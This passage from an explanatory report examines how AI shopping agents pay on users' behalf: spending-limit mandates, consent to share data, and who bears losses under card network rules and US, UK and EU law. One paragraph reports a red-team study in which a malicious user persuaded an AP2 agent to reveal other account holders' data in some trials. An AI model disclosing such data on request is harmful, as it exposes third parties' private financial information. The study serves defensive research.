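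Another gap, according to an Internet-Draft on the IETF website, is that Verifiable Intent's limits describe the transaction but not outside conditions, such as whether the account has enough money at that moment. The draft proposes new limits to cover these conditions, but publication on the IETF website doesn't make it a standard.

### Approving one purchase or many

Mastercard illustrates the two modes of Verifiable Intent with tennis equipment. In immediate mode, the user approves "these 3 tennis balls for $5.99". Because this identifies the product and the price, the user can catch a mistake before paying. In autonomous mode, the user asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a shop called Tennis Warehouse. This covers every combination the shop sells within that budget, most of which the user has never seen. An agent could buy a beginner a $290 racket designed for professionals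 and still obey every limit.

More detailed limits can narrow that range. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* lets a user restrict the merchants and the items, and its *Payment Mandate* adds limits on the payee, the payment method, the amount and how often the agent may reuse the approval. It also allows a total budget, which matters for repeat purchases because ten purchases with a $50 limit on each could still cost $500. However, the user has to think of the limits in advance, and tight limits may leave the agent with nothing suitable to buy.

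If the man approves each purchase, he needs less foresight, but he has to be available when the agent is ready to pay, and he will catch a wrong size only if he reads the details. Fourez suggests a compromise in which the merchant reads the signed record and decides whether an autonomous purchase needs further confirmation. That could work for an unusual order at an honest shop, but a merchant trying to deceive the agent would have no reason to ask for confirmation.

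### Consent to share spending data

Both networks also want agents to know more about their users. Visa had already invited users to share their purchase history when Mastercard introduced Insight Tokens in September 2025. TechIntelPro's *Mastercard Advances AI Payments with New Tools, Standards* (2025) describes the tokens as a way to offer "personalized, permissioned consumer experiences".

Permission to see someone's spending history is separate from permission to pay. A person who lets an agent spend $150 on shoes has not agreed to reveal what they spent on hotels or medicine last year. A spending limit doesn't protect that information, and a chargeback can't undo its disclosure. Verifiable Intent can hide details of a purchase from companies that don't need them, but an agent that recommends products based on someone's history has to see at least part of that history or a summary of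 it.

An agent with access to many people's data can also leak it. Debi and colleagues ran another ten trials of their AP2 system in which a malicious user asked for information from other accounts. The system exposed another person's data in two trials and went partway toward doing so in three more. The accounts were synthetic, and the researchers did not test Visa's data sharing or Insight Tokens. They recommend that software outside the AI model check who is asking before it releases any data, so that a user can't get the data just by persuading the agent.

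## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, and what regulators have said

When the man disputes the $140 charge for shoes he didn't want, he, his issuer, the shop or the company that runs the agent could end up paying. No law in force in the US, the EU or the UK deals specifically with purchases by AI agents, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). Older payment laws and the card networks' own rules therefore determine who pays. Chargeflow sells merchants help with chargebacks, so it benefits if they worry about the lack of a specific law.

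### The networks' rules

Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow describes the terms in section 4.1.23 of the Visa Core Rules dated 24 October. The company that runs the agent must get the cardholder's consent and verify their identity before it stores a credential or acts on an instruction, and every instruction needs an expiry date. The agent may use only the criteria the cardholder has set, and must pay with the token issued for it. An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days.

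Another clause makes the cardholder responsible for any action the agent's company takes. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, quotes Visa's wording: "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Read literally, this covers even purchases that violate the cardholder's instructions, although other clauses forbid the agent from making them.

The clause mainly weakens a claim that the agent's purchase was fraud. Visa's rules cannot take away rights that federal law gives a shopper, and they leave ordinary disputes in place. A person who orders shoes on a website is responsible for that purchase too, but can still dispute it if the shop sends nothing.

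Mastercard's position is less clear. The law firm FBT Gibbons found that, as of April 2026, Mastercard's public Transaction Processing Rules did not mention agents, and that Mastercard's terms for agents appeared in programs such as Agent Pay. Mastercard has since expanded Agent Pay and published "rules of the road" that require clear user intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent. Chargeflow found nothing about liability or disputes in the expansion or the rules.

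In September, Sataua asked Mastercard who would be responsible if an agent made an incorrect, fraudulent or unauthorized purchase. The company referred her to Verifiable Intent, its signed record of the user's instructions, but did not say who would pay for a purchase outside those instructions. It said cardholders would keep their current protections, but these were not designed for an agent's mistakes.

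American Express has gone further, promising in early 2026 to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. The value of that promise depends on what the company counts as an error. Buying size 9 shoes is plainly an error if the customer asked for 10.5, but perhaps not if he forgot to give his size. American Express issues many of its own cards, so it can absorb these losses more easily than Visa or Mastercard, which would have to persuade thousands of banks to do so.

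### US law on credit and debit cards

Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, a credit cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use. Use is unauthorized if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority, which matters most here, exists when a person's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for them, regardless of any private instructions. A shop that receives a valid token from a registered agent has good reason to believe that the agent may act for the cardholder. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, concludes that apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

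Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. They have 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge.

Debit cards come under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A consumer is liable for up to $50 in unauthorized transfers if he reports the problem within two business days, and up to $500 after that. If he misses a 60-day deadline, he can lose everything the thief takes later. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which interprets Regulation E, says that if a consumer gives a card or code to a relative or co-worker who then spends more than agreed, the consumer is fully liable until he tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card.

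Lawyers disagree about whether this extends to software. Goodwin considers it largely settled, between a customer and a bank, that someone who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* finds no clear answers in federal or state law. Chargeflow reports that Fenwick and the Consumer Bankers Association both question whether an agent counts as a "person" under Regulation E. Goodwin's reading seems more likely to prevail, because the company running the agent is a legal person and the customer gave it access. But nobody has yet applied either regulation's test to an AI agent.

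### Three disputed purchases

The table gives the probable result of three disputes in the US.

| What happened | Network rules | Credit card law | Debit card law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief enrolled the man's card | The issuer refunds him, then may recover the money from the shop | He owes at most $50 | He owes $50 or more, depending on how soon he reports it |
| His agent spent more than his limit | Visa holds him responsible; Mastercard has no clear public rule | He probably pays, if the agent had apparent authority | He probably pays |
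| His agent kept to the limit but bought the wrong size | He pays, unless the shop takes the shoes back | He probably pays, but can argue that he never accepted the shoes | He probably pays |

The cardholder is best protected when a thief makes the purchase, because the thief had no authority to act for him. Under the networks' zero-liability policies, he usually doesn't owe even the first $50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the issuer generally reimburses the cardholder first, and can then charge the loss back to the merchant unless the merchant has enough evidence that the cardholder authorized the payment and passed an identity check.

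A passkey can keep that loss with the issuer. Chargeflow, citing the payment processor Worldpay, says agent payments through the networks' programs follow the usual liability rules for tokens. A shop should get the liability shift if those rules accept the passkey check as authentication of the cardholder and the payment includes proof of it. Some passkey checks may not qualify, such as one from the day the man enrolled his card. A shop that takes Mastercard's advice to skip the issuer's 3-D Secure check for verified agents gives up the usual route to a liability shift and has to rely on the token's terms instead. Passkeys will matter to more merchants as 3-D Secure becomes less common. Visa (2026) scheduled one of its 3-D Secure programs to end in September as it moved to newer methods.

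According to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, the division of losses among merchant, issuer and agent platform is largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond fraud.

Suppose the man set a limit of $150 and his own agent spent $170. Visa should refuse to supply the token for $170, so either the agent sent Visa the wrong limit or the shop charged more than the agent had reported. If the shop overcharged him, he has an ordinary dispute and should win it. If the agent sent the wrong limit, he probably has to pay the shop and seek compensation from the agent's company. Goodwin notes that a company can comply with the network's rules and still face a customer's claim for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority.

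That claim would rest on general law. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) lists agency law, which holds people responsible for what their agents do with actual, apparent or implied authority, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which covers contracts made by automated systems. The Act's provision on errors concerns mistakes a person makes while dealing with someone else's automated system, whereas here the automated system made the mistake.

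The wrong size is a harder case still, because the shop sent the size 9 that the agent ordered. FBT Gibbons describes a similar case in which an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, and concludes that Regulation E probably gives the consumer no remedy. With a credit card, the man could refuse the shoes and argue that he never accepted them. Goodwin warns merchants to expect such claims from customers who simply dislike what the agent chose. If the issuer sides with the customer, the merchant bears the loss in practice, even though it filled the order correctly.

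Many shops would take the shoes back, but some purchases can't be returned. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every instruction but has a one-hour connection, in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck his bags. The passenger could argue that his instructions implied a ticket he could use. Goodwin expects the outcome to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

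OpenAI has avoided some of these disputes for now. ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, requires biometric approval for each payment. An agent therefore can't exceed a limit without the user knowing, but a user who approves the wrong item will find it harder to blame the agent. OpenAI plans to add pre-approved purchases but hasn't said when.

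These outcomes also depend on the agent paying by card. FBT Gibbons points out that x402, the stablecoin protocol, has no chargebacks. Many stablecoin companies can freeze or reverse a transfer, but usually do so only at the request of a government or the police. A shopper whose agent pays through x402 loses most of the protection described here, perhaps without knowing it.

### Payment law in the UK and the EU

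Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with their provider. Someone else may start the payment on the payer's behalf, so an agent needs no special legal status. Payment providers usually bear the loss from unauthorized payments unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. These rules protect payers from theft, but it is unsettled whether someone who lets an agent use their card with a $150 limit has consented to a $170 purchase.

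EU law has similar rules on consent. It also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments, meaning two independent proofs of identity, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint. The customer's approval must apply to a specific amount and payee. This requirement is easy to meet when the agent presents a final basket for approval, but not when the agent will choose the shop later, because the payee is not yet known.

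The card networks have two categories of payment, those the cardholder starts and those the merchant starts. Merchants can take some later payments while the customer is away, as they do for subscriptions. FBT Gibbons explains that the networks link each of these to an earlier payment in which the customer took part. If an agent buys from a shop the customer has never used, no such earlier payment exists, so the purchase fits neither category.

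Visa has shown that the simpler arrangement works. In July 2026 it announced live agent purchases involving more than 30 European issuers and four merchants, including lastminute.com and Frasers. Visa says every purchase used a passkey and followed a verified user's explicit instruction, and that passkeys "support compliance" with strong customer authentication. These purchases don't settle how the law applies to an agent that buys without supervision.

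Consumer law may help more than payment law when an agent buys shoes in the wrong size. Shoppers in the EU and the UK can generally return goods they bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. The man might have to pay the postage, but he wouldn't need to prove that the agent made a mistake. The right does not cover airline tickets, so it would not help the passenger with the impossible connection.

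### What regulators have done

The European Commission has gone furthest, proposing the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Article 26 covers AI agents that make contracts for consumers. According to Chargeflow, a consumer would choose one of three settings when first using an agent: approve every contract, approve only those that meet certain criteria, or let the agent buy alone. Under any setting, an agent's provider that gets a fee for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, would have to disclose this and get the consumer's approval. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

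The European Parliament and the Council can still change the text, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the act enters into force. Article 26 would make it clearer what the man had delegated, and he would keep his consumer rights even if he let the agent buy on its own. But the article excludes financial services and leaves the validity of contracts to national law, so it would not directly decide who pays for the shoes.

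In a July consultation, HM Treasury asked whether the UK's rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for agent payments. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by 16 November. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment companies, had said in March that it was working with the Treasury on this question.

In April, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, saw no need for legislation. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026), the committee judged that firms had not adopted agentic AI in a way that posed systemic risk, called existing regulation flexible, and asked the Bank and the FCA to identify the risks. We can infer little about consumer protection from this, because shoppers could lose many small disputes without endangering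 a bank.

Chargeflow found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as of November 2026. In August 2025 the bureau began to reconsider who may access a consumer's financial data as their representative, and whether that representative must put the consumer's interests first. FBT Gibbons expects the outcome to affect which AI companies can offer shopping agents, but not who pays for the agents' mistakes.

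Other US officials have given their views without making rules. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents but warned companies against using agents to escape blame. The same month, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller called trust the biggest barrier to agent shopping and listed liability among the unsolved problems.

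### Whether disputes need new rules

Olaseni Alabede, a vice president of product at Visa, sees agent purchases as "just another channel". In PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use Trust and Identity to Build Agentic Commerce*, he advises acquirers to treat them as they once treated online and mobile shopping. His view is partly supported by how earlier payment technologies developed. Shaping Tomorrow notes that chip cards, 3-D Secure and tokens all spread under the networks' own standards before supervisors acted, but adds that a person started each of those payments, so there was less doubt about what the customer wanted.

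Chargebacks911, which manages disputes for merchants and banks, disagrees. It warns that the industry is building agent commerce "from the wrong end", with almost no provision for contested purchases (Financial IT, *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*, 2026). Eaton's *Agentic Commerce* (2026), on the company's website, makes the same case and urges the industry to settle who is responsible before agents become common. Chargebacks911 and Chargeflow, which keeps 25% of the money it recovers, both profit from fear of disputes. But Visa also sells dispute services, including one that uses generative AI to write merchants' responses.

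The warning has a factual basis. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* reports finding no dispute code for agent purchases in either network's public guides, and no standard place to record the user's instructions or the agent's reasons for its choice. It also says that a Visa cardholder who denies making an online purchase still uses the same dispute category as before AI agents could shop. Visa's program for contesting false fraud claims, Compelling Evidence 3.0, helps a merchant show that the cardholder took part in a purchase, but that proves little when the cardholder admits sending the agent to shop.

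Merchants have the most immediate need for better records. Chargeflow cites figures from Arkose Labs, a bot-detection company, showing that only 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026 carried a verified Web Bot Auth signature. Most shops that serve agents therefore have no cryptographic proof of which agent placed an order. Disputes can also cost merchants more than the sale, because card networks monitor merchants with high dispute rates, and payment processors may penalize or drop them. Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk to the agent's company, but small merchants usually lack the bargaining power.

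Banks have to decide whether to handle each complaint as an unauthorized transfer, a billing dispute or a network chargeback. FBT Gibbons advises them to decide this before many complaints arrive, because each option gives the customer different rights. It also warns that AI companies generally don't have to test their models to the standard regulators require of banks. A cautious bank could bar agents from using its cards, but its customers would lose the service.

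The most direct proposal for consumers comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank worried that rules written for humans will slow the adoption of agents. In March it asked the CFPB to update Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. This would address the gap FBT Gibbons identified for debit cards, but someone would still have to pay for each correction.

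Better evidence could settle many disputes over spending limits, since a reliable record would show whether the agent or the shop had exceeded the limit. It would help less with the wrong size. Even if a log showed that the agent misread 10.5 as 9, a chargeback could only move the $140 between the man's bank and the shop's. The agent's company made the mistake, but it is not a party to the chargeback unless it also sold the shoes. Visa can disqualify the company and the man can sue it, though few people would sue over a pair of shoes. A new dispute category would help him only if the networks also made agent companies pay for such errors, or if issuers agreed to cover them, as American Express has.
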